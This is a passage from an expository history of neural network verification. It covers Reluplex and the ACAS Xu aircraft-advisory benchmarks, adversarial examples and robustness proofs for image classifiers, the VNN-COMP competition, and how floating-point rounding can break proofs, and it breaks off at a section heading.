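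When all variables are within their bounds, Reluplex looks for a pair that breaks the ReLU rule. It repairs the pair by setting f to max(0, b) or by setting b to f, and pivots first if the variable being changed is basic. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, which simplex must then fix. If every bound and every ReLU rule holds, the current values are a solution.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output y. The first ReLU receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of their outputs. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The starting tableau is

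a₁ = b₁ − x
a₂ = b₂ + x
a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂,

where the three extra variables must all equal zero, so that the equations describe the network. Every variable starts at zero, which puts y below its lower bound of 0.5.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too small |
| 1. Raise y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0.5 |
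| 2. Pivot a₃ with f₁, return a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| 3. Set b₁ to f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0.5 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, return a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0.5 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with b₂, return a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The second ReLU is now correct as well, since max(0, −0.5) = 0. The answer is yes, and x = 0.5 is an example. This input would disprove an engineer's claim that the output always stays below 0.5. Reluplex found it without splitting into cases.

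(Katz and colleagues describe the output of this network as always identical to its input. With the equations they print, it is the absolute value of the input, which is the same thing only when x is not negative.)

### Tighter bounds and splits

When there is no solution, repairs alone could go on forever, so Reluplex also uses the equations to tighten the bounds. Suppose we want to know whether y can reach 1.5 in the small network. Since x lies between 0 and 1, b₂ = −x is never positive, so the second ReLU is off and f₂ is zero. The first ReLU passes x on unchanged, so f₁ is at most 1. Then y is also at most 1 and cannot reach 1.5.

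Tightening the bounds is not always enough. If x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, either ReLU could be on, each could output up to 1, and the bound on y is only 2. Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits the pair into two cases when the count reaches a limit. If the first ReLU is on, x is not negative, so the second is off and y is at most 1. If the first is off, f₁ is zero and y is again at most 1. So y cannot be 1.5 in either case. One split was enough for two ReLUs because fixing the first also determined what the second contributed.

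Tighter bounds also made the aircraft networks manageable. Katz and colleagues allowed five repairs to a ReLU before splitting on it, a limit they had found to work well. After they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often fixed all the others as active or inactive.

Reluplex can also use a contradiction to undo several splits at once. If it is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth without trying their other cases.

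Reluplex can also take a shortcut when a ReLU's incoming sum can fall only slightly below zero. It ignores the negative range and treats the ReLU as on. Any counterexample it finds this way is real, but failing to find one does not prove the property, because the solver has not searched the ignored range.

Rounding errors also built up over millions of pivots. Every 5,000 pivots, the program measured the error by substituting the current values into the original equations. If the error was above 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the tableau from the original one with a short series of pivots. Most runs needed at most two rebuilds.

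### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it. For neural networks, the problem is whether some input and its output satisfy given linear conditions. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it.

For the other half of the proof, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not r" as 1 − r, and it computes a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

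1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

A clause's value is 0 if all three of its parts are 0 and 1 if at least one part is 1, because the ReLU keeps the value at 1 when two or three parts are true. The output node adds up these values, so with n clauses the output can equal n only if every clause is true. A program that could decide whether a network's output can equal n could therefore also solve 3-SAT.

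One difficulty remains, which is that a network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. To force each input x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues added nodes that compute

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work. The expression lies in that range for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, it is zero.

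The theorem is still true, because the proof can use a different expression, x − max(0, 2x − 1). This rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Requiring it to be zero leaves only x = 0 and x = 1, and the rest of the proof works exactly as it does for true and false.

### Ten properties and 171 queries

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the aircraft networks. Each problem was to determine whether a certain output could reach a certain value, and in every case it could. The time limit was four hours per problem. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Yices solved two, in 1 and 37 seconds, and MathSat solved the same two in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours. Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer problems, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest.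 Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

This is good evidence about the SMT solvers, but the comparison with Gurobi may be unfair. The researchers encoded each ReLU for Gurobi using an on/off variable and a very large constant M. Before Gurobi splits the problem into cases, it allows the on/off variable to be a fraction. With M = 1,000 and the variable at one half, a ReLU that receives 0 may output anything up to 500, so the linear problem hardly restricts the network. Constants calculated from the actual bounds of each node would have given Gurobi a much tighter linear problem to start from. All eight questions also had a solution, so the comparison did not test how well the solvers could prove that none exists.

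The main experiment checked ten properties, some of which apply to most of the 45 networks and others to only one. Cordeiro and colleagues mention nine properties, but the Reluplex paper defines and tests ten, and Ladner and colleagues also count ten in the current competition benchmark. "COC" in the table stands for "clear of conflict".

| Property in plain words | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours for settled queries |
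|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: COC scores below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: COC is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never COC | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never COC | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
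| 6. Intruder far away: COC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away after strong left: COC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Total | 171 | 130 | 36 | 5 | 243.7 |

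Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 queries in about ten days of computing. The average proof took five minutes for property 4 and 2.7 hours for property 1. Property 7, which it could not settle, covers all distances, directions, headings and speeds at once. The deepest chain had 69 splits, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs in each network.

Reluplex refuted property 8 by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same kind of discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

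Katz and colleagues reported that the behaviour behind the 35 refutations of property 2 was acceptable after all. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. This explains why "clear of conflict" can score worse than the previous advisory. It does not fully explain the refutations, in which "clear of conflict" scored worse than all four turns, including those in the opposite direction. The solver could only show that the property was false, so people had to decide whether to change the network or the requirement.

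The plain descriptions also make some properties sound broader than they are. Property 6 seems to cover every distant intruder, but its formal version covers only those at least 40 degrees from straight ahead whose heading is within about 0.3 degrees of opposite to the aircraft's own. This range includes less than a thousandth of all possible headings. Properties 5, 9 and 10 also restrict the heading to a range of less than a degree.

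Property 3 has a different limitation. The proof rules out an absurd advisory, but in a situation where even the right one can hardly help. The intruder is at most 1,800 feet away and the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet, and the system will not issue another advisory.

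### Robustness queries on the same networks

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, a data-dependent property that the usual account places at a later stage. They took five arbitrary input points for one of the aircraft networks and checked whether its advisory would stay the same if every input changed by at most δ, for five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. Reluplex proved robustness in 19 of the 25 queries and found counterexamples in the other 6, taking about nine hours in total.

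All six counterexamples came from two of the points. At both, the network was robust for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05. At the other three, it was robust even for δ = 0.1. Proving robustness usually took longer for larger regions. For the slowest point, the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at δ = 0.1.

A counterexample here may be correct behavior, because the system has to switch from one advisory to another somewhere, and near that boundary a small change in the inputs should change the advisory. Julian and colleagues scaled the inputs to a range of one before training. If δ refers to the scaled inputs, a change of 0.1 could move the intruder by about 6,000 feet, and different advice may well be correct. Katz and colleagues accepted that different points would need different values of δ. The task-based properties are easier to interpret, since each one specifies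 which advisory is wrong.

They also defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network on any two inputs within δ of each other and requires every score to agree within ε. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region. Reluplex could prove this global property only for small networks.

Katz and colleagues also discussed two 2016 studies that examined the robustness of networks around given inputs, so in this case the work on controllers came later.

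### Solving times since 2017

The aircraft networks became a standard benchmark, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the oldest in the field. The annual competition now applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six properties to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report a limit of 116 seconds per query in 2026, so a tool has at most six hours for the whole set. In 2017, the average proof of property 3 took 11 minutes.

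The limit is only an upper bound on how long a solved query takes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the competition dropped its speed bonus that year, so all correct answers within the limit earn the same points. Better hardware helps today's tools meet the limit, since most entrants use graphics processors, which perform many calculations in parallel.

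Researchers at George Mason University considered many existing benchmark problems too easy or too hard to test modern tools well, so they wrote a program called Relusplitter. It rewrites an existing problem's network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that could be either on or off. The problems it starts from include ACAS Xu. The 2026 competition also added two sets of 50 queries based on the aircraft networks. Both sets require version 2.0 of the competition's specification language, which can describe several networks in one property.

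### What the proofs leave out

All ten properties concern a single evaluation of a single network, but ACAS Xu adds up the scores for several possible states before it chooses an advisory. A property can hold in each of those states and still fail for the total. Suppose an intruder is almost straight ahead, and the system considers it equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right:

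| Possible state | COC | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly left | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Intruder slightly right | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The lowest score is the best. The network does not choose "clear of conflict" in either state, so it satisfies property 3, but the system as a whole does choose it. These scores are invented, and the real networks may never behave this way, but the proof does not rule it out. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 are safer in this respect because they require one particular advisory to have the lowest score, and an advisory with the lowest score in every possible state also has the lowest average.

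The system also adjusts the network's scores before using them. One adjustment makes it harder to end a strong turn, so that the aircraft does not stop avoiding the intruder too soon. A proof about the raw scores may not hold for the adjusted ones.

The proofs also do not cover the closed loop, in which each advisory affects the next inputs and helps to decide which network runs next. A left turn may be reasonable at one moment and a right turn a few seconds later, but together they can cancel out and leave the aircraft on a collision course. Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with an existing analysis of an ACAS X controller in table form, which had looked for regions where no collision can occur. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) observed that most later work still checked the networks separately from the aircraft, and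 they found the complete loop unsafe.

Finally, the standard used to judge a network can itself be wrong. For property 8 that standard was the table. Julian, Lopez and colleagues show a simulated encounter in which an aircraft following the table turns left too late, then reverses its turn to pass behind the intruder, and has a near mid-air collision. An aircraft following the network starts the same left turn earlier and passes safely in front. A network proven to always agree with the table would have led to the same near-collision as the table.

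## The move from control requirements to robustness around data, 2013 onwards

The designers of ACAS Xu could describe wrong advice in advance because every input to their networks had a physical meaning. A single pixel has no such meaning, so the designers of image classifiers had no comparable requirement to prove. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a discovery about how classifiers fail that gave these designers a usable requirement, although the paper was not about verification.

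### Images that change class

Computer vision researchers had assumed that if a network classifies an image correctly, it also classifies correctly any image that looks the same. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by looking for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where m is the number of pixel values and the last condition keeps them valid. The exact problem is hard to solve. They therefore minimised a weighted sum, c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), in which the loss falls as the network comes to favour label l, and adjusted the weight c.

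The method worked on every image and network they tried. They altered pictures that AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, had classified correctly. A person can hardly see the changes, but AlexNet then labeled the pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

Their results on handwritten digits show why nobody had noticed such failures earlier. One network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes made no errors on its training images. Carefully chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify all of them, but random noise of 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors. Like the narrow spike in the cart's controller, these failures occupy regions that random tests rarely hit. Images altered to fool a network with 200 nodes per layer also gave the 100-node network an error rate of 20%, so the failures were not accidents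 of one training run.

This turned every labelled image into a requirement that all images within a small distance ε of it must get the same label. Nobody has to define what a cat is to write such a requirement. Pulina and Tacchella's "local safety" had a similar form by 2012, but now there was evidence that good networks violated such requirements. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of the effect, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem as still unresolved.

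### Linear programs inside one linear region

Other researchers soon proposed faster searches for adversarial examples and ways of training networks to resist them, but they typically measured robustness with the same search that had supplied the training examples. To provide a more objective measure, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined the robustness of a network f at a data point x̂ as the distance to the nearest input with a different label:

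ρ(f, x̂) = inf {ε ≥ 0 : some x with ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε has a different label from x̂}.

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change in any single pixel. One can calculate ρ exactly by writing the network as linear constraints with an on-or-off choice for each ReLU, as in the solver studies. Bastani and colleagues considered this intractable for real networks, so they fixed each ReLU in its state at x̂. The network is linear in the region where those states hold, so a linear program can find the nearest input there with another label.

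A network with one input shows what this leaves out. Let the class be A whenever the score

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(−x)

is positive, and let the data point be x̂ = 0.1. The first ReLU is on at this point and the second is off, so the linear program works with s = 1 − x on the region x ≥ 0. The class changes at x = 1, which gives an estimate of 0.9. But for negative x the score is 1 + 4x, which reaches zero at x = −0.25, only 0.35 away. The estimate can never be too low, but it can be far too high, so the method finds adversarial examples without being able to prove that there are none.

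The linear program was nonetheless better at finding adversarial examples than the 2013 method. Bastani and colleagues took a digit classifier with 99.08% accuracy and counted the test images for which each method found an adversarial example within 20 of the 255 brightness levels. The 2013 method found one for 1.32% of the images, and the linear program for 7.15%. Retraining the network on the 2013 method's examples reduced that method's rate to 0.99%, but the linear program still found adversarial examples for 6.97% of the images. Retraining on the linear program's examples instead reduced its rate to 5.03%.

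The network had mostly learned to resist one particular search for adversarial examples. This is a strong argument for proof, because a search may miss adversarial examples that exist. A larger network, for small colour photographs, was 91% accurate, but at least 61.5% of its test images had adversarial examples. Retraining lowered that figure by only two percentage points.

### A search through the layers

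In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues wanted a guarantee that small changes to an image would not change the label a classifier gives it. Their motive was still partly control, since they had in mind self-driving cars, where the label for a road sign may be the input to a controller. Human judgement is the standard for classifying images, so they asked the user to supply a region around an image in which people would give every image the same label, and a set of small changes, called manipulations, that should not affect the label.

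Stored images make an exhaustive search possible in principle, because each pixel takes only whole-number values. In practice there are too many combinations. If each of the 784 pixels of a digit may stay the same or change by one level in either direction, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. Huang and colleagues searched the network's hidden layers as well as its input:

1. Choose a region and a set of steps in one layer.
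2. Apply the steps repeatedly and check whether the label changes at any of the points reached.
3. If it does not, map the region into the next layer, choose steps there that can reproduce the previous ones, and repeat.

The search is conclusive if the steps are minimal, meaning that any label found partway through a step also appears at one of its ends. Huang and colleagues' smallest experiment shows that a search can otherwise miss points with a different label. They trained a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 nodes to tell points above a curve from points below it. They then tested one point and its eight neighbours, one unit away in each direction, and all nine had the same label. The region also contained points with the other label, and the tool found one after moving to the first hidden layer.

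They acknowledged that computing minimal steps is not practical, and their tool approximated the third step to save time. When the tool found no errors in a large network, the result was therefore a weaker guarantee than the theorem offered. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that later work could guarantee minimal steps if the network had a Lipschitz constant, which Zakrzewski's grid method had also required.

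The tool did run on much larger networks than Reluplex could handle, including VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. It reported one picture of a street sign as safe when it was allowed to change 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the network's second layer. That is only 0.6% of the layer, so most possible changes went unexamined. On a second street sign, changing 6,346 values changed the label to "bird house". On a smaller network trained on German road signs, the tool took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30.

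### Straight lines around each ReLU

Rüdiger Ehlers presented a method with a firmer guarantee in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If the value c entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output d satisfies

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the bent ReLU curve. A linear program can combine the triangles for the whole network.

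Take the small classifier again and ask whether the label stays the same within 0.3 of the data point, so that x lies between −0.2 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic allows ReLU(x) to be 0.4 and ReLU(−x) to be 0.2 at the same time. It therefore gives s ≥ 1 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.2, which settles nothing. The triangles give

ReLU(x) ≤ ⅔(x + 0.2) and ReLU(−x) ≤ ⅓(0.4 − x),

and so s ≥ ⅓ + ⅔x, which is at least 0.2 on this interval. This proves robustness without splitting into cases. The lines keep the connection between the two ReLUs, whereas the intervals lose it.

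If the triangles are too loose to settle a question, a SAT solver, which searches through combinations of true and false values, sets particular ReLUs to on or off. After each group of choices, a linear program checks whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is, the solver finds the few choices that caused the contradiction and never tries that combination again. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), the triangles are tighter than the approximation in Reluplex. Ehlers's tool, Planet, also handled nodes that output the largest of their inputs. These nodes are common in image networks, and Reluplex did not support them.

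Ehlers tested Planet on two tasks, one of which used a network that predicted whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. A simulator had labelled 3,000 cases for training and could give the correct answer for any other input. An engineer could also have written task-based requirements, for instance that vehicles far apart and moving away from each other on straight paths must not count as colliding. For each of 100 cases, Ehlers instead looked for the largest ε, up to 0.05, within which the label stayed the same. Researchers therefore sometimes chose robustness even when they could have checked something else. It was also convenient, because anyone with a data set could generate hundreds of queries automatically.

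The other network classified handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy and had 1,341 nodes. Planet proved in under two minutes that changing each pixel by up to 8% could not make the network label a particular image of a 3 as a 4. For changes of up to 12%, it had not produced an answer after four hours. Each query covered only one wrong label, so proving robustness against all the wrong labels for this image would have taken eight more queries.

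### Output ranges under the heading of robustness

Two other works from 2017 often appear in accounts of the move to robustness, although neither is mainly about it. In one of them, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues computed the guaranteed smallest and largest output of a network over a set of inputs bounded by flat surfaces. Their algorithm uses gradient descent to find a local minimum, then eliminates it and looks for a lower one, with linear programs to guide the search. They named perception and control as applications and compared their tool with Reluplex.

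In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) bounded a network's maximum sensitivity, their term for how far its output can move when its input moves by a limited amount. They ran the network on sample inputs and used the sensitivity to bound its outputs for the inputs in between, much as Zakrzewski had done with a Lipschitz constant. Like Thrun, and like Pulina and Tacchella, they used a robot arm as their example, in this case a model of an arm with two joints.

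Both papers continue the older work on output bounds. They are still relevant to robustness, because a method that computes output ranges can prove it. The input set is then a small box around an image, and the method computes the range of the correct label's score minus another label's score. If the whole range is positive, the network does not assign the other label to any input in the box.

The dates also do not fit a simple move from controllers to data. Work by Bastani and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues came before Reluplex and started from the 2013 discovery. Huang and colleagues knew the 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella and described it as an early approach that handled only six neurons. The methods therefore have some continuity with the earlier solvers, but the new property came from machine learning.

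### Three groups of properties

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that people now verify into three groups. They give a formula only for local robustness, but the others are easy to write in the same style:

| Group | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Local robustness of a classifier | for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x̂) |
| Hyper-properties | Global robustness | for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ |
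| Domain-specific | Never "clear of conflict" (COC) when the intruder is ahead and approaching | for all x in B: f_COC(x) > min f_j(x) over the other advisories j |

Here B is the box of inputs that describes the situation, and the lowest score wins.

Cordeiro and colleagues define hyper-properties as guarantees for any input, not just those near the data. Global robustness, which compares two copies of a network, has to be defined on scores, because almost any useful classifier would violate a version defined on labels. The small classifier changes its label at x = 1, so inputs on either side of that point have different labels however close they are. Confidence-based robustness, a more recent variant, allows labels to change near the boundary, where the network is not confident.

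The groups overlap in practice. For the annual verification competition, Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties to be verified are ordinary robustness around a data point, with up to 16 sensor readings changing by 5 to 40%. Others require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs do. A third kind requires monotonicity, meaning that shifting the readings one way must not move the estimate the wrong way. Monotonicity compares two inputs near a data point and depends on knowing what the readings mean, so it has something in common with all three groups.

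### Small regions, arbitrary distances and robust mistakes

An obvious objection to local robustness is that it covers very little of the input space. Suppose ε is 0.1 for a digit image with 784 pixels. The box around one image is at most 0.2 wide in each dimension, so it fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the space of possible images. The boxes around all 60,000 images of a standard training set together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of it.

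Volume is a poor measure, however, since nearly all possible images are meaningless noise. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that a network will never receive. The inputs it will receive pose a more serious difficulty. Szegedy and colleagues noted that pictures of the same object from different viewpoints can be far apart in pixel values, so a proof about one photograph of a pedestrian does not extend to the next photograph.

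Bastani and colleagues' measurements suggest a partial answer. If the test images are a random sample of the images the network will receive, the share of them with a proof of robustness estimates the share of future images that would have one. The reasoning is statistical, as in Zakrzewski's random testing, but each sample is a whole region instead of a single point. It fails if the camera, the weather or the streets differ from those in the sample.

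Another answer is to choose regions that reflect real variation. One competition benchmark feeds images from a generative network to a digit classifier. The task is to determine whether the classifier is right about every slanted version of a digit that the generator can produce within given limits. Another benchmark covers the movements of a camera inside a room, but these can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so such proofs are far from covering a robot that drives around the room.

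The choice of ε is also open to criticism, because no law of vision determines it. In a benchmark on power grids, the size of the disturbance was adjusted by testing whether a standard attack could easily find a violation. This makes good test problems for solvers, but a proof at that ε may mean little to a grid operator. If ε is too large, the requirement becomes wrong, as it may have been for some of the aircraft queries, where inputs within ε of each other called for different advice.

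Ehlers avoided choosing ε for the vehicles by reporting the largest value for which the proof succeeded, but someone must still decide whether that value is large enough. It is better to derive the region from a known source of error. Zakrzewski's noise bound came from the accuracy of fuel sensors, and Ehlers tried something similar for scanned digits. Stains on paper have soft edges, so he required the changes to neighbouring pixels to differ by at most 5% but otherwise let them be any size. Planet proved in nine minutes that no such stain could make the network classify the 3 as a 4.

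Finally, a network can be robustly wrong, for example by labelling a stop sign as a speed limit throughout the region. The usual remedy, as in local safety, is to compare with the true label instead of the network's own. The share of test images that a network classifies correctly, with a proof that the label holds throughout the region, is its certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier:

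| Images and permitted change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certified accuracy resolves the objection for labeled images, but it has considerable drawbacks. The first two rows use the same architecture and the same kind of images, and the network trained for the larger change has an accuracy 26 percentage points lower. Even at 2/255, a change too small to see, about one in five correct answers has no proof.

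### A common language and a yearly competition

Robustness queries are easy to produce in large numbers, which made it practical to compare tools on shared problems. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Since the second edition, competing tools have read the properties to verify in a common language, VNN-LIB, and the network from a separate file.

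A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. For an image of a 3, it reads roughly as follows:

The constraints bound each of the 784 inputs and require at least one other output to be at least as large as y₃: 0.25 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.35, …, 0 ≤ x₇₈₄ ≤ 0.05, and (y₀ ≥ y₃ or y₁ ≥ y₃ or … or y₉ ≥ y₃).

If no input satisfies the query, the network is robust around that image.

The first version of the language was too limited for many other properties. It could refer to only one network at a time, so it could not express global robustness directly. It also had no formally defined syntax, and Cordeiro and colleagues complained that a one-line robustness formula could take a couple of thousand lines. Benchmark designers worked around the limits by changing the networks. For example, researchers at Stony Brook University wanted to compare the output of an aircraft taxiing controller with a linear function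 of its input. A query could not relate the two, so they added connections that carried the input through to the output layer.

The developers of VNN-LIB announced version 2.0 on the *vnn-list* Google Group in December 2025. It has a formal grammar and can handle several networks and nonlinear operations. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in VNN-LIB 2.0.

That track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. Grouping them by their descriptions gives a rough picture of what the field now tests:

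| Main subject | Benchmarks | Queries | Parameters per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 11 | 2,227 | 4,000 to 138 million |
| Control | 4 | 338 | 275 to 203,000 |
| Other | 9 | 808 | 100 to 68 million |

Robustness accounts for 66% of the queries and control for 10%. A single benchmark distorts these figures by contributing 1,080 robustness queries about two small networks that classify sentences. If each benchmark is weighted equally, as in the final score, robustness accounts for 46% and control for 17%.

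The control networks are much smaller, but their properties often cover much more of the input space, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to which result is stronger. One control benchmark, *cersyve*, checks safety certificates, which are functions that separate safe states from unsafe ones. Its 12 queries must hold over the entire bounded state space.

Control benchmarks make up a larger share of the second track, which contains benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the main track. Three of its six benchmarks concern aircraft advisories or adaptive cruise control, and all three exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. The older version of the language may have favoured robustness because robustness was a property it could express, although one year's entries are not enough to be sure.

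Alpha-beta-CROWN won both tracks in 2026. Like Planet, it encloses each ReLU between straight lines, but it carries the bounds from layer to layer on a graphics processor instead of solving a large linear program each time. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately simple tool. It tries a standard attack, then two methods of calculating bounds in turn, without splitting into cases. It still settled 1,551 queries, or 46%, so the leading tools' totals include many easy problems.

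The number of tools has grown as well. Kaulen and colleagues counted eight teams in 2025, and the 2026 results list 13 tools.

### Proofs that rounding can break

Eight of those 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Some of these were ordinary programming errors. To find more of them, the competition includes networks whose answers the organisers already know. One set encodes logical formulas in ReLUs, inspired by Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete. Another, SoundnessBench, includes properties with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. If a tool claims to prove one of these properties, the organisers know it is wrong.

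Rounding can make a proof fail even when the tool has no such bugs. Suppose a network computes the score

s = (100,000,000 + x) − 100,000,000 − 0.5

and chooses class A when s is positive. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, the exact score is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.4, so the label is provably A. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The first addition therefore loses x completely, the score comes out as −0.5 and the label changes. A program that did the subtraction first would get the right label. Two computers can thus run the same network, add the same numbers in a different order and disagree.

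Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but the errors matter when a property holds only narrowly. Such failures may rarely happen by accident, but an attacker can search for one, as Jia and Rinard did.

A verifier's own calculations can also go wrong. Ehlers used double-precision arithmetic and treated two values as different only if they were at least 0.0001 apart. The results agreed with those of Yices, which calculates exactly, but this comparison covered only particular problems and did not bound the error. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding on an ordinary processor, while most of the leading tools rely on graphics processors for speed.

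In principle, a safety margin solves the problem. If the deployed program's scores never differ from the ideal network's by more than η, it is enough to prove that the ideal network's score for the correct class exceeds every other by more than 2η. The verifier must also bound its own rounding errors, and η must hold for the program and processor in use. Cordeiro and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should either verify the actual program or show that guarantees about the ideal network also hold for it.

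Some counterexamples have fractional pixel values, so they cannot be stored as ordinary image files. Bastani and colleagues found that rounding an adversarial image's pixel values to whole numbers often restored the correct label.

The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool proved the original property while another refuted a slightly different one. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its limits exactly and recalculated every output with a fixed version of one program. They acknowledged that the result, though reproducible, still depends on that program's rounding.

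In the longer term, they plan for every tool to supply a proof that an independent program can check. This would catch programming errors in the verifiers, but it would protect a deployed network from rounding errors only if the proof covered the arithmetic the network actually uses.

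## Verifying the network together with the system it controls, 2018 onwards

Most VNN-COMP queries concern a network on its own, but a proof that an aircraft's network never gives a certain advisory does not show that the aircraft stays clear of others. In 2018 several researchers returned to controllers and this time included the system being controlled. In May, Xiang and Johnson (2018) wrote in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* that they knew of no earlier method for verifying a closed loop with a neural network in it. In November, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) called their work the first in *Verisig*. Both groups overlooked Scheibler and colleagues, who in 2015 had encoded a network and the cart and pole it controlled in one formula.

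### The lost link between state and command

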